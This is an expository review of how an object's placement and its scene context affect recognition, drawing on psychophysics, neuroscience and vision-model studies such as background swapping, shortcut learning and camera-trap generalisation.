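# How object placement and scene context affect recognition in people and in vision models

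## Typical placement, scene context and how dependence on them is measured

Most objects have usual places. An aeroplane usually appears high in the view, and a kettle usually appears in a kitchen, next to a sink more often than next to a bed. People recognise objects faster and more accurately in their usual places, and computer vision models learn to use the same regularities from large collections of ordinary photographs. Researchers disagree about whether using context this way is a strength or a defect. Some hold that knowing where things belong is part of recognising them. Others hold that a model that relies on the surroundings uses them as a substitute for recognising the object, and that this fails when the object appears somewhere unusual.

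Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a failure in *ORIC*. They showed GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a picture of an office with a train in it. The model correctly identified a computer mouse but failed to recognise the train, although the train is prominent. It made the opposite error on a picture of a baseball field, where it correctly said there was no car but reported a sports ball that was not there.

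Both mistakes fit what is typical of the scene, since offices do not contain trains and baseball fields usually have a ball somewhere. It is less clear why GPT-5 made them. The office setting may have kept the model from identifying a train it could otherwise identify, or the model may have extracted too little from that part of the picture to identify a train in any setting. Separating these explanations requires more precise terms than "context" and a way to measure dependence on it.

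### Four meanings of context

Absolute location is the object's position in the image or in the viewer's visual field, such as the upper left. *Object Vision in a Structured World* (Kaiser, Quek and colleagues, 2019) explains how a typical place in a room becomes a typical place in the visual field: a ceiling lamp falls in the upper part of the view until the person looks straight at it, and a carpet falls in the lower part. In a photograph, the object's position in the frame also depends on where the photographer aimed. Relative location is the object's position with respect to other objects. A lamp usually hangs above a table, so a lamp below one is odd wherever the two appear in the image.

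Co-occurrence is how often two kinds of object appear in the same image, regardless of arrangement. It is high for tables and chairs and very low for beds and elephants. Background is the general look of the place, such as its walls, grass or sky. In *The role of context in object recognition*, Oliva and Torralba review evidence that a coarse statistical summary of the image can carry this information without the individual objects being recognised first. They also averaged hundreds of photographs, each shifted and scaled so that a keyboard was in the centre. A monitor and a table were visible in the average, although the photographs had not been chosen for containing them. The same procedure with fire hydrants showed little more than a ground plane, so the surroundings of some objects are far more informative than those of others.

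Scene context is everything in the image except the object itself, including the background, other objects and layout. An object's absolute location, meaning its position in the frame, is separate from scene context. If an experimenter paints everything around a keyboard grey, the scene context disappears but the keyboard's position stays the same. An object has typical placement when it appears in its usual place with the things that usually accompany it, and atypical placement otherwise. An object is congruent with a scene if people expect to find it there, and incongruent if they don't.

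In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a coffee mug to show how far these kinds of context can be varied separately. In simulated apartments, they photographed the mug on a table, then lifted it 25 centimetres into the air, moved it to a surface where mugs seldom stand, enlarged it to two, three or four times its size, or replaced its surroundings with plain grey. The mug stayed in the centre of the camera's view, so its absolute location never changed. Lifting it breaks its relation to the table but leaves the background and neighbouring objects nearly as they were. Enlarging it breaks its familiar size relative to its neighbours, which the four meanings do not quite cover. A model could recognise the misplaced mug but not the floating one, and a single score for "context" would hide that difference.

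### Kinds of vision model

A classifier only names what is in an image, while a detector also draws a box around each object it names, usually with a confidence score. A detector's errors are easier to trace because each name is tied to a place in the image. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant at various positions into a photograph of a living room. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. It also stopped reporting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, which it had found before the elephant was added.

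A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same learned filters at every position in an image. The term refers to a model's internal design, so classifiers and detectors can both be convolutional. A vision-language model is trained on images together with text. Some, such as CLIP, score how well an image matches a phrase, while others, such as GPT-5, answer questions in sentences. Some models are hybrids, such as open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around objects in whatever category the user types in.

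### Why an ideal observer uses context

An ideal observer is a hypothetical viewer that combines all its evidence according to the rules of probability. Suppose it sees a flat grey rectangle that must be either a keyboard or a tray. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{keyboard} \mid \text{look, room})}{P(\text{tray} \mid \text{look, room})} = \frac{P(\text{look} \mid \text{keyboard})}{P(\text{look} \mid \text{tray})} \times \frac{P(\text{keyboard} \mid \text{room})}{P(\text{tray} \mid \text{room})}$$

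provided that keyboards and trays look the same in one room as in another. The first factor on the right is the evidence from appearance, and the second is what the room contributes. Let the appearance favour "keyboard" by 4 to 1, meaning that a keyboard looks like this four times as often as a tray does. Let a desk favour keyboards by 9 to 1 and a bathroom favour trays by 9 to 1. The object is in fact a keyboard.

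| Appearance, keyboard to tray | Room, keyboard to tray | Combined odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | desk, 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 | keyboard, correct |
| 4 to 1 | bathroom, 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | tray, wrong |
| 100 to 1 | desk, 9 to 1 | 900 to 1 | keyboard, correct |
| 100 to 1 | bathroom, 1 to 9 | 100 to 9 | keyboard, correct |

The answer in the second row is wrong, but it was still the most likely one given the object's appearance and the room. If bathrooms contain 900 trays and 100 keyboards, and 40 per cent of the keyboards and 10 per cent of the trays have this ambiguous look, the observer meets 40 keyboards and 90 trays that look alike. Answering "tray" every time misnames the 40 keyboards but is right 90 times out of 130, compared with 40 times for an observer who ignores the room and answers "keyboard" based on appearance alone.

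When the object's appearance favors a keyboard by 100 to 1, the observer is right in both rooms. To get the keyboard wrong in the bathroom, it would have to treat the room as more than 100 to 1 against keyboards, when the true figure is 9 to 1, or lose enough visual evidence between the image and the answer for the ratio to fall below 9 to 1. An error despite clear visual evidence is therefore the sign of over-reliance on context, while an error on a blurred or half-hidden object is not. Oliva and Torralba similarly observe that the influence of context on people becomes evident when the object is small, occluded or camouflaged. In their example, viewers of a street scene describe two identical blobs, one turned by 90 degrees, as a car and a pedestrian.

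Li and colleagues explain GPT-5's errors in the same terms, saying that when the evidence from the object's own region is weak, the model answers according to what the scene leads it to expect. They add that training that rewards guessing over abstaining makes models rely on that expectation even more. This explanation is hard to apply to the office picture because the answer does not show how strong the evidence was inside the model. The train is plain to a person, but the model may have trusted the scene too much or recognised the train poorly, and the example fits both explanations about equally well.

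Bomatter and colleagues built a model that relies less on the scene when it is confident about the object. It makes one prediction from the cropped object and another from the object and scene together, estimates its confidence *p* in the first, and weights the two predictions by *p* and 1 − *p*. The ideal observer doesn't need this extra step, because it multiplies the odds from the object and the scene, so strong evidence from the object already dominates. But a trained network's internal odds are not guaranteed to be right.

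The odds based on the room must also hold in the test. Tests of atypical placement deliberately change those odds. If an experimenter puts half of all keyboards in bathrooms, for example, the 9 to 1 figure is false for that test, and an observer that keeps using it is no longer ideal.

### When a cue is a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the cue is absolute location. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position,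 its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned position and nothing usable about shape. They note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut because, unlike their network, it does not have separate connections for every position.

Nothing in the training pictures showed that position was the wrong rule to use. Shape would also have solved the task, as would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The same holds for the desk and the bathroom as cues. The room is a reliable cue while keyboards are mostly on desks, but it becomes a shortcut in a test set that shuffles their locations. Much of the disagreement about context is over which of these two situations a vision model should be able to handle.

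### Measuring the dependence

The usual measure of dependence on placement and context is the typicality gap, which is a model's score on typically placed objects minus its score on atypically placed ones, in percentage points. A model that scores 80 per cent on the first group and 71 on the second has a gap of 9 points. The gap can narrow even when a model gets worse on both groups. If the scores fell to 70 and 64, for example, the gap would be only 6 points. A gap above zero also does not prove that a model relies too much on placement and context, because even an ideal observer has a gap whenever some of the objects are ambiguous.

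A more direct check compares a model's answers on the same object with and without its surroundings. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) uses this comparison, starting from the hypothesis that the two answers should match for an object that belongs in the scene and differ for one that does not.

 If the object alone yields "keyboard" and the object in its bathroom yields "tray", the room changed the answer.

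Either approach needs a rule for deciding which placements are typical. Experimenters long relied on intuition, but Greene (2013) argues in *Statistics of high-level scene context* that intuition reflects what is plausible rather than what is probable. For example, one well-known experiment used a sand castle as the object that fits a beach, though most beaches have no sand castle. Greene instead counted 48,167 hand-labelled objects in 3,499 scenes.

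Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, count pairs of objects. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which scores how much more often two categories share an image than chance predicts:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here *p(i)* and *p(j)* are the shares of images that contain each category, and *p(i,j)* is the share that contain both. The score is zero when the two categories are independent, positive when they appear together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often. Dividing by −log *p(i,j)* keeps the score between −1 and 1, so scores for rare and common categories can be compared.

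Suppose toasters appear in 0.002 of all images, microwaves in 0.013, and both together in 0.0005. Chance predicts 0.002 × 0.013 = 0.000026, so the pair is about 19 times as common as expected. The natural logarithm of 19.2 is 2.96, −log 0.0005 is 7.60, and the NPMI is 2.96 / 7.60, or about 0.39. If cars appear in 0.1 of all images, and cars and toasters appear together in 0.00002, that pair is a tenth as common as chance predicts and scores about −0.21. A score of 1 requires that neither category ever appears without the other. Even if every toaster appeared with a microwave, the toaster and microwave pair would score only 0.70, because most microwaves would still appear without a toaster.

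To turn these scores into a typicality gap, Gairola and colleagues take one category at a time and rank its possible companions. An image is typical if it shows the category with a companion from the top fifth of the ranking and none from the bottom fifth, and atypical if the reverse is true. They computed the scores from 117,266 photographs in COCO, a collection with labels for 80 everyday categories, and also used them to design STRANGE-Bench, a set of synthetic test scenes. The synthetic scenes cover pairs that never appear together in the photographs, such as toaster and giraffe. The score for such a pair is undefined because the formula takes the logarithm of zero, and there is no photograph of the pair to test a model on.

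NPMI covers only one of the four meanings of context. It depends on whether a toaster and a microwave are both present, but not on how many there are or where they are, so a toaster on the ceiling of an ordinary kitchen would count as typical. For background, the dataset in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) grades objects as low, medium or high in relatedness to a scene by comparing numerical representations of the scene's name and the object's name. Li and colleagues instead use CLIP to compare the object's name with the whole image. In their sample, objects that were present and suited the scene averaged 23.83, while those that were present but incongruous averaged 20.77. Because the image includes the object, the score can also be lower when the object is small or half-hidden. For absolute location, *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (2015)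 describes a method that divides photographs into a grid and estimates how much of each cell a given category usually fills. By that measure, the toaster on the ceiling would be atypical, provided the camera was level.

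## Evidence from human vision that placement is part of recognition

To show that placement is part of recognition, psychologists had to show that people see a misplaced object less well in a glance too short for them to reason about why it is there. If people identified objects before taking in the surroundings, a kettle on a bed would look odd but would be no harder to recognise than a kettle in a kitchen.

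### Five relations between an object and its scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, proposed five relations between an object and an ordinary scene. Most objects rest on a surface (Support) and hide whatever is behind them (Interposition). They appear in some kinds of scene but not others (Probability), occupy certain places within those scenes (Position), and have a familiar size relative to the things around them (Size). A viewer could in principle check Support and Interposition without knowing what the object is, but would have to identify it to check the other three. Probability is congruence between object and scene, and Position is largely relative location.

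The researchers made 247 line drawings by laying 42 objects over 17 backgrounds, and 96 students looked at all of them. On each trial, a student read a name such as "fire hydrant", looked at a fixation point, and then saw a drawing for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second eye fixation. A mask of random lines immediately replaced the drawing, with a dot marking where one object had been. The student answered yes or no to whether that object was the one named, and the correct answer was yes on half the trials.

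Students missed 24.9 per cent of the objects that stood in a normal relation to the scene and 45.0 per cent of those that broke one or more of the relations. Miss rates alone can mislead, because a student who says no to everything misses every object. The researchers therefore also calculated d′, a measure of sensitivity that takes account of false alarms, meaning trials on which the student said yes and the named object was not there:

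$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the student says yes equally often whether or not the object is there. The scores in the table are adjusted for differences in the objects' size, camouflage and distance from the fixation point.

| Relation broken | Example | False alarms | d′ |
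|---|---|---|---|
| None | hydrant on the pavement | 16% | 1.70 |
| Interposition | a building shows through the hydrant | 13% | 1.77 |
| Probability | hydrant in a kitchen | 15% | 1.42 |
| Support | hydrant floating in the air | 16% | 1.24 |
| Position | hydrant on top of a mailbox | 17% | 1.05 |
| Size | hydrant larger than a building | 27% | 0.61 |

Breaking Interposition did not lower sensitivity, while giving an object the wrong size lowered it by more than half. These results are hard to reconcile with a visual system that first works out surfaces and depth, then identifies each object, and only then relates the objects to one another. In such a system, the relations that depend on an object's identity would be worked out too late to affect its identification. Yet breaking any of the three relations that depend on identity lowered sensitivity, and breaking Size or Position lowered it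 the most.

The comparison of Position with Probability bears most directly on placement. A viewer could tell from a list of a kitchen's contents that a hydrant does not belong there. But to tell that a hydrant is in the wrong spot on a street, the viewer has to register where it is relative to the mailbox. If the visual system listed the objects first, Position violations would impair performance less than Probability violations, but they impaired it more.

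Biederman and colleagues also tested whether a misplaced object makes the other objects in a scene harder to detect. In one drawing, a huge sofa floats in a street that also has an ordinary hydrant on the pavement. Students detected objects like the hydrant, which the researchers called "innocent bystanders", as well as they did in drawings with nothing wrong, so they had evidently still understood the scene. The researchers concluded that this understanding either made the misplaced object harder to detect or didn't help with it as it did with the other objects.

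In a second experiment, 48 students knew in advance which object to judge and where it would appear, and had only to decide whether anything was wrong with it. After another 150-millisecond view, they detected 88 per cent of the violations and wrongly reported one for 10.3 per cent of the normal objects. So people can perceive these relations in a single glance. This result alone does not show that the relations affect recognition. The evidence for that comes from the first experiment, which is why critics challenged it.

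### Guessing or seeing

A student who reads "sofa" and then glimpses a street has a reason to answer no without having seen any object. Biederman and colleagues accepted that guessing could explain why their students were less likely to falsely report a truck in a kitchen than a frying pan, but they denied that it explained the misses. If students had said no whenever something looked wrong at the dot, they would also have made fewer false alarms when the object there was misplaced. Their false alarm rate was instead 2.7 percentage points higher in that case.

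Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*, objected that the students could still have been guessing from the name. Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, explains the flaw they identified in how d′ was calculated. Students raised more false alarms when the name suited the scene, but the calculation averaged the false alarms for suitable and unsuitable names. The invented figures below show how this affects d′ for a viewer who sees equally well in every scene but says yes more readily when the name fits.

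| | Name suits the scene | Name does not suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when the object is there | 80% | 60% |
| Says yes when it is not | 40% | 20% |
| d′ using each column's own false alarms | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| d′ using the average, 30% | 1.37 | 0.78 |

Averaging the two kinds of false alarm makes a greater willingness to say yes look like a difference in perception. Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found the original effect when they calculated d′ the original way, but it disappeared when they kept the two kinds of false alarm separate.

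They then changed the task so that viewers saw the scene first, with no name to guess from, and afterwards chose between two names or two pictures. Either both options suited the scene or neither did, so knowing that the scene was a farm did not help them choose. Viewers did no better with congruent objects, and in one experiment they did better with incongruent ones. In a follow-up by Hollingworth and Henderson, *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, viewers had to tell apart two examples of the same kind of object, and a suitable scene again did not help. The researchers concluded that the visual system analyses an object and matches it to memory without using what the person knows about scenes.

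This objection is strongest against the Probability result. A hydrant on the pavement and a hydrant on a mailbox have the same name and appear in the same street, so a preference for names that suit the scene would affect both scores equally and cannot explain the drop from 1.70 to 1.05. Students could still have used the dot to guess, since one who saw it above a mailbox might have reasoned that no hydrant would have been there. But that reasoning would probably have reduced false alarms for objects in the wrong position, and the rate for these was 17 per cent, against 16 per cent for objects in their normal position. The evidence that a wrong position within a suitable scene impairs recognition is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than the evidence that a wrong scene does, although most of the later work examined the wrong scene.

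Davenport raised two doubts about the forced-choice experiments. Whenever a scene contained an incongruent object, that object was the one tested, which gave incongruent objects an advantage over congruent ones. The experiments also repeated the same objects and scenes many times in both congruent and incongruent pairings, which may have gradually erased the effect of congruence.

In experiments published in 2004, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter used 28 colour photographs, each with one prominent object pasted into a setting. They showed each picture only once, for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Viewers then typed what the object was, with no names suggested before or after. They named objects more accurately in a suitable setting, such as a priest in a church, than in an unsuitable one, such as a priest on a football field. They also named the setting more accurately when the object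 suited it.

Her viewers identified objects best when there was no background, which complicates the case. They did better with a suitable scene than with an unsuitable one, but worse than with none. Separating an object from its background takes effort, and in these photographs a familiar setting did not help enough to make up for it. An earlier experiment that Biederman and colleagues cite found that objects were slightly easier to identify in a scene than alone, but only when the background did not camouflage them.

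Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the naming test in Italian with the original pictures. Their 12 participants correctly named 77.4 per cent of the objects in suitable scenes and 56.0 per cent in unsuitable ones. The researchers suspected that part of this gap came from colour and shape, because a sandcastle matches the colour of a beach and a priest's robes may match the church wall.

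In a second experiment, they removed all colour and paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp, showing each object in both the street and the living room. The gap shrank to 13.3 points, with 63.0 per cent correct against 49.7. In a third experiment, they gave participants a cue about where to attend, which was correct on about two-thirds of trials. The scene had the same effect whether participants attended to the object or the background. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reports another replication of the naming result.

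These studies avoid the faulty calculation by not suggesting a name, but people can still guess. Someone who makes out a tall thin shape with a bulb on top, and knows that the scene is a street, will type "streetlight". That answer is right when the object is a streetlight and wrong when it is the living-room lamp, and matching the two objects' shapes makes the guess more tempting. The naming studies show that a suitable scene helps people name an object correctly, but we cannot tell from typed answers whether the object also looks clearer to them.

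There is direct evidence that an object may look less clear when it fits its scene. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* starts from predictive-processing theories, which hold that the brain responds less to what it expects. In two online experiments with 300 participants in total, people were worse with congruent objects at noticing changes and at a discrimination task designed to exclude response bias. Gronau (2021), in *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, reviews a divided literature in which people repeatedly spot changes to incongruent objects sooner, but do better with congruent ones in several studies that ask what the object is. Both patterns can hold if the scene supplies evidence about the object's identity without making its details any sharper. A congruent scene therefore still helps with recognition in the sense of naming, which is also what a classifier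 does.

### Absolute location in the visual field

Kaiser and colleagues review experiments on where an object appears in the viewer's visual field, which none of the five relations covers. These experiments show a single object without a surrounding scene and vary only whether it appears in its usual part of the visual field or in another part. Viewers have no scene to guess from, so the results do not depend on the dispute over guessing from context.

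Some of these experiments use continuous flash suppression. One eye sees a rapidly changing pattern, which keeps an object shown to the other eye invisible for several seconds, and the experimenter measures how long the object takes to become visible. Objects and parts of faces become visible sooner in their typical places. This happens even when the viewer does not have to name the object, so it is hard to explain as a preference for a likely name.

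Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. In one study that Kaiser and colleagues describe, researchers recorded activity in the lateral occipital cortex, an area at the side and back of the brain that responds strongly to objects, and tried to decode which object a person was seeing. They decoded a lamp or a carpet more accurately when it appeared in its usual part of the visual field, which is the upper part for a lamp and the lower part for a carpet. Other researchers found the same effect with parts of the face and body. For example, an eye produces a more distinctive activity pattern in the upper visual field than in the lower.

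Electrical recordings show that within the first 140 milliseconds after an object appears, the brain represents it most strongly if it is in its typical place. The same holds for parts of faces. Kaiser and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons themselves are tuned to typical locations, and that the effect is not solely a correction sent back after the object has been recognised. The early timing makes a late correction unlikely but does not exclude fast feedback within the visual system.

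Better evidence on that point comes from receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus makes it respond. Researchers map the receptive field of a patch of cortex by moving a checkerboard across the view and recording which positions make the patch respond. In regions that respond most to faces, the receptive fields are small and close to the centre of gaze, where faces fall when people look at them to identify someone. Regions that respond most to places have larger fields that reach far into the periphery. In English speakers, the fields of regions that respond most to words extend further sideways than up and down, like a line of text. Because a checkerboard is neither a face nor a word, recognising it cannot have shifted the fields towards where faces or words are likely to appear.

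The proposed explanation is that a person sees a category of object mostly in one part of the visual field, so the neurons that respond most strongly to that category come to cover that part most densely. An object there would then produce a more precise and distinctive response than the same object elsewhere.

The benefit is greatest in cluttered scenes. When two objects fall within one neuron's receptive field, they compete for its response, and the neuron responds more weakly to each than it would to that object alone. This competition increases as the processing of the two objects overlaps more. Kaiser and colleagues argue that an ideal visual system would represent every object precisely at every location, but that the cortex has limited resources. Representing objects most precisely where they usually appear reduces the overlap, and therefore the competition, in ordinary scenes. The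 cortex then represents an object in an unusual place more coarsely.

Two steps in this account are weaker than the rest. First, the receptive-field findings are about broad categories such as faces and words, which occupy the centre of vision because people look straight at them. Kaiser and colleagues extrapolate from these categories to individual objects, proposing only as a possibility that neurons preferring lamps cover the upper visual field and neurons preferring carpets the lower. Second, they leave open whether the visual system favours the object itself or features that tend to go with it, such as a characteristic shape or texture.

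Comparisons between individuals give some support to the link between receptive fields and performance. The size of a person's receptive fields in the face region predicts how well they recognise faces, and their size in the word region predicts reading speed. These are correlations, and practice could produce both the receptive fields and the skill. That would still fit the view that people learn placement along with the object.

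### Objects arranged in groups

An object's location relative to other objects has its own effect on recognition. Bar and Ullman (1996) found in *Spatial context in recognition* that people recognised individual objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in proper rather than improper spatial relations. Kaiser and colleagues report that, under flash suppression, a lamp above a table becomes visible sooner than a lamp below one. A control experiment found that the objects' relative and absolute locations each contribute to this advantage.

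The leading explanation is that the visual system groups objects. It may process a table with chairs beside it, a lamp above and a carpet below as one dining set rather than as several objects, which would leave fewer items to compete.

Brain imaging can test this. If the brain handles a sofa and a television separately, the activity pattern for the pair should be close to the average of the patterns for each object alone. The average matched fairly well when the sofa faced away from the television but less well when the sofa faced it, so the brain's response to the pair included something that neither object produced by itself. The same test gave a similar result for a person playing a guitar. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that additional groups of neurons, formed through long exposure, respond only when the familiar arrangement is present.

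The grouping effects are stronger for a lamp above a table or a mirror above a sink than for a mirror above a table or a lamp above a sink, although all four pairs have a plausible object on top. This is evidence that the effects are not fully explained by the visual system having learned a simpler pattern, such as that large square shapes tend to be below small ones.

If people see a familiar arrangement as a few groups, they should underestimate how many objects it contains. Carter and Kaiser (2024), in *An object numbering task reveals an underestimation of complexity*, tested this with schematic kitchens and living rooms of 10 to 20 objects. They made a second version of each room by shuffling the objects, keeping their overlap and distance from the centre roughly the same. Participants saw two rooms side by side for 1.25 seconds and chose the one with more objects.

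The researchers compared the number of objects in a typical room with the number in a shuffled room that looked equally full. If a typical room needed 11 objects to look as full as a shuffled room with 10, the ratio would be 1.1. Without any grouping, it should be 1. Among the 33 participants in the first experiment, the ratio was reliably above 1. The effect also appeared with textured backgrounds, which made it harder to judge fullness by the amount of white space. It occurred only when the rooms were upright. Turning a room upside down keeps its colours and shapes but destroys the familiar arrangement, so the arrangement probably caused the effect.

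Carter and Kaiser had also expected people to be less precise when comparing two typical rooms than when comparing two shuffled ones. They found this in the first experiment but not in the second, so only the underestimation is secure. That result supports the idea that people group familiar arrangements, but because it is about counting, the evidence that grouping helps people recognise anything has to come from the other studies.

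Grouping seems to need attention. Gronau timed people looking for a target category, such as animals, while pairs of other objects flashed up. People dealt with related pairs faster than unrelated ones when they attended to both objects, but most of that advantage disappeared when they attended to only one. This seems to conflict with Munneke and colleagues' finding that a background helps wherever people direct their attention. Forming a coarse impression of a whole scene may take less attention than relating two particular objects. Munneke and colleagues suggest something similar.

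The flash-suppression results on arrangement also call for some caution. An earlier study had reported that scenes with an incongruent object break through suppression sooner than ordinary ones, which would mean that people relate objects to backgrounds before seeing either. *Scene Integration Without Awareness* reports three experiments that found no convincing evidence of this effect, and Gronau describes a relative consensus that people do little or no such linking without awareness. The failed replication tested objects and backgrounds, so it does not cast doubt on the advantage of a single lamp high in the visual field. The advantage of a lamp above a table is more open to doubt, because it requires the visual system to relate two objects that the viewer cannot yet see.

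### Brief glances and longer looks

Nearly all the drops in recognition caused by unusual placement come from experiments that make objects hard to see. Researchers show the pictures for 80 or 150 milliseconds, cut off further processing with a mask, or hide the object altogether with a flickering pattern. The object's appearance then provides only weak evidence, so an ideal observer would use placement too. These experiments are good evidence that people use placement early and without being asked to, but they provide no evidence that placement overrides appearance when the object is easy to see.

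The wrong context also impairs recognition only partly. Participants in the first experiment by Munneke and colleagues still named 56 per cent of the objects in the wrong scene after seeing them for less than a tenth of a second. When the students tested by Biederman and colleagues detected a misplaced object, they took 31 milliseconds longer than for a normal one. That figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers had to leave out 36 of the hardest drawings, which had too few correct answers to average. Knowing where to look makes detection much easier. In a related experiment that Biederman and colleagues cite, a dot marked the place before the scene appeared, and people detected objects with 90 per cent accuracy after seeing the scene for only 100 milliseconds.

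Misplaced objects are harder to see at first, but when people have time to look around, they give these objects more attention than ordinary ones. In a 1979 eye-tracking study, first looks at improbable objects averaged 650 milliseconds, compared with 300 for likely ones, and people remembered the improbable objects well. Biederman and colleagues doubted that the extra 350 milliseconds went into recognising the object, since a glance less than half that long is often enough. They thought most of the extra time reflected interest in the object.

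## The view that scene context is a shortcut in image recognition

People misname a misplaced object mostly when they have barely seen it. Researchers who regard context as a shortcut argue that vision models can fail even when the misplaced object is in plain view. They attribute this to the training and test photographs, which usually come from the same sources and so tend to show objects in the same settings. If cows stand on grass in both sets, a model can score well without learning much about cows.

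Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) raised this objection to the most popular tests of object recognition in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They gave three photographs to Clarifai's commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included water and seashore but no animal. For another seaside picture, the closest label it gave was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, but the usual way of training makes errors like these likely.

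### How training produces the dependence

Suppose a model has to say whether an image contains a cow, and that it has only two features to go on: how strongly the image shows a cow's shape, $x_s$, and how much grass it shows, $x_g$. The model gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_s x_s + w_g x_g)}}$$

Training compares *p* with the label *t*, which is 1 if there is a cow and 0 if there is not. It then changes each weight by a small step η times the error times the strength of the feature:

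$$\Delta w_s = \eta\,(t-p)\,x_s \qquad \Delta w_g = \eta\,(t-p)\,x_g$$

The label "cow" does not identify which pixels are the cow, so the learning rule treats grass and shape alike. A picture of a small cow in a large field might have a shape strength of 0.4 and a grass strength of 1.0. Training on it would then raise the weight on grass two and a half times as much as the weight on shape.

Pictures of empty fields push the weight on grass back down. The weight stays above zero as long as grass is evidence for a cow beyond what the shape provides, and an ideal observer would also use grass this way. The problem is that training corrections shrink with the error. Once the model gives cows on grass a probability of 0.99, the error is 0.01, a fiftieth of what it was at the start, and the model learns little more about shape from those pictures. Only pictures of cows away from grass would still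 produce large corrections, and people seldom take them.

*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives real counts for a similar case. In COCO-Stuff, which adds labels to the COCO photographs, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. A model that missed the skis in all 29 but no others would still be right on 98.7 per cent of the ski images.

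### Unfamiliar and swapped backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested whether models could recognize familiar animals in new places. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. No photographer chooses the shot, and the background at each site hardly changes. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 categories of animal such as coyotes and bobcats. They trained the models on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested them on pictures taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine sites not used in training.

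They measured a classifier by its error rate and a detector by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that is high when a model finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms.

| Test | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole image (error) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier, image cropped to the animal (error) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detector (mAP) | about 77 | about 71 |

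The classifier's error rate more than doubled at the new sites. The detector's performance dropped much less, so finding an animal in an unfamiliar place was easier than naming it.

This experiment measured how much recognition depends on a familiar background. It did not test incongruent backgrounds, since the same species live across the region. Lighting, camera angle and camera type also varied between sites along with the background, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. Each site had its own mix of species too, but the overall mix was similar in the two test sets, and the researchers doubt that it explains the loss.

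Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 11.4. The remaining gap can't come from anything outside the box, but it could come from the light on the animal or the background in the corners of the box. Some errors seem to have more to do with the animal itself. At one new site, the classifier labeled a bobcat as a cat in three consecutive frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. *WildIng* (2026), which still uses these pictures to test models on new regions, lists poor light, motion blur and vegetation in front of the animals among the pictures' difficulties. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the worst failures in new regions to both unfamiliar species and new backgrounds.

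Swapping backgrounds behind the same object removes most of these complications. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They used nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and musical instruments, so a random guess is right 11 per cent of the time. They measured how much a model depends on the background as its accuracy when the background comes from the object's own class minus its accuracy when the background comes from a random class. Both sets of pictures have cut edges, so the edges alone cannot explain the difference.

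A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on only these nine classes scored 89.9 per cent with backgrounds from the right class and 75.6 per cent with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points, and the gaps for the other networks ranged from 7.8 to 22.0. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with the object removed still got 40 to 50 per cent right. A little of that success may come from the size of the hole, which is a clue to the size of the object.

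The best-known figure from this work, 87.5 per cent, is the share of objects for which the researchers could find at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. Because they searched for the most misleading background, this figure does not measure how often an ordinary scene misleads a network. To estimate that, they compared the network's answers for each unaltered photograph, its object on a random background, and its background alone. In about 3 per cent of photographs, the background made the network misclassify an object it would otherwise have got right, while in about 35 per cent the network needed the background to answer correctly.

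The 35 per cent figure is probably too high, because some of the photographs that seemed to need their background may have been misclassified only because of the cutting and pasting. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 86.0 per cent on such photographs, 73.8 per cent on objects pasted onto a background from the right class, and 53.6 per cent on objects pasted onto a random background. Its accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from the right class.

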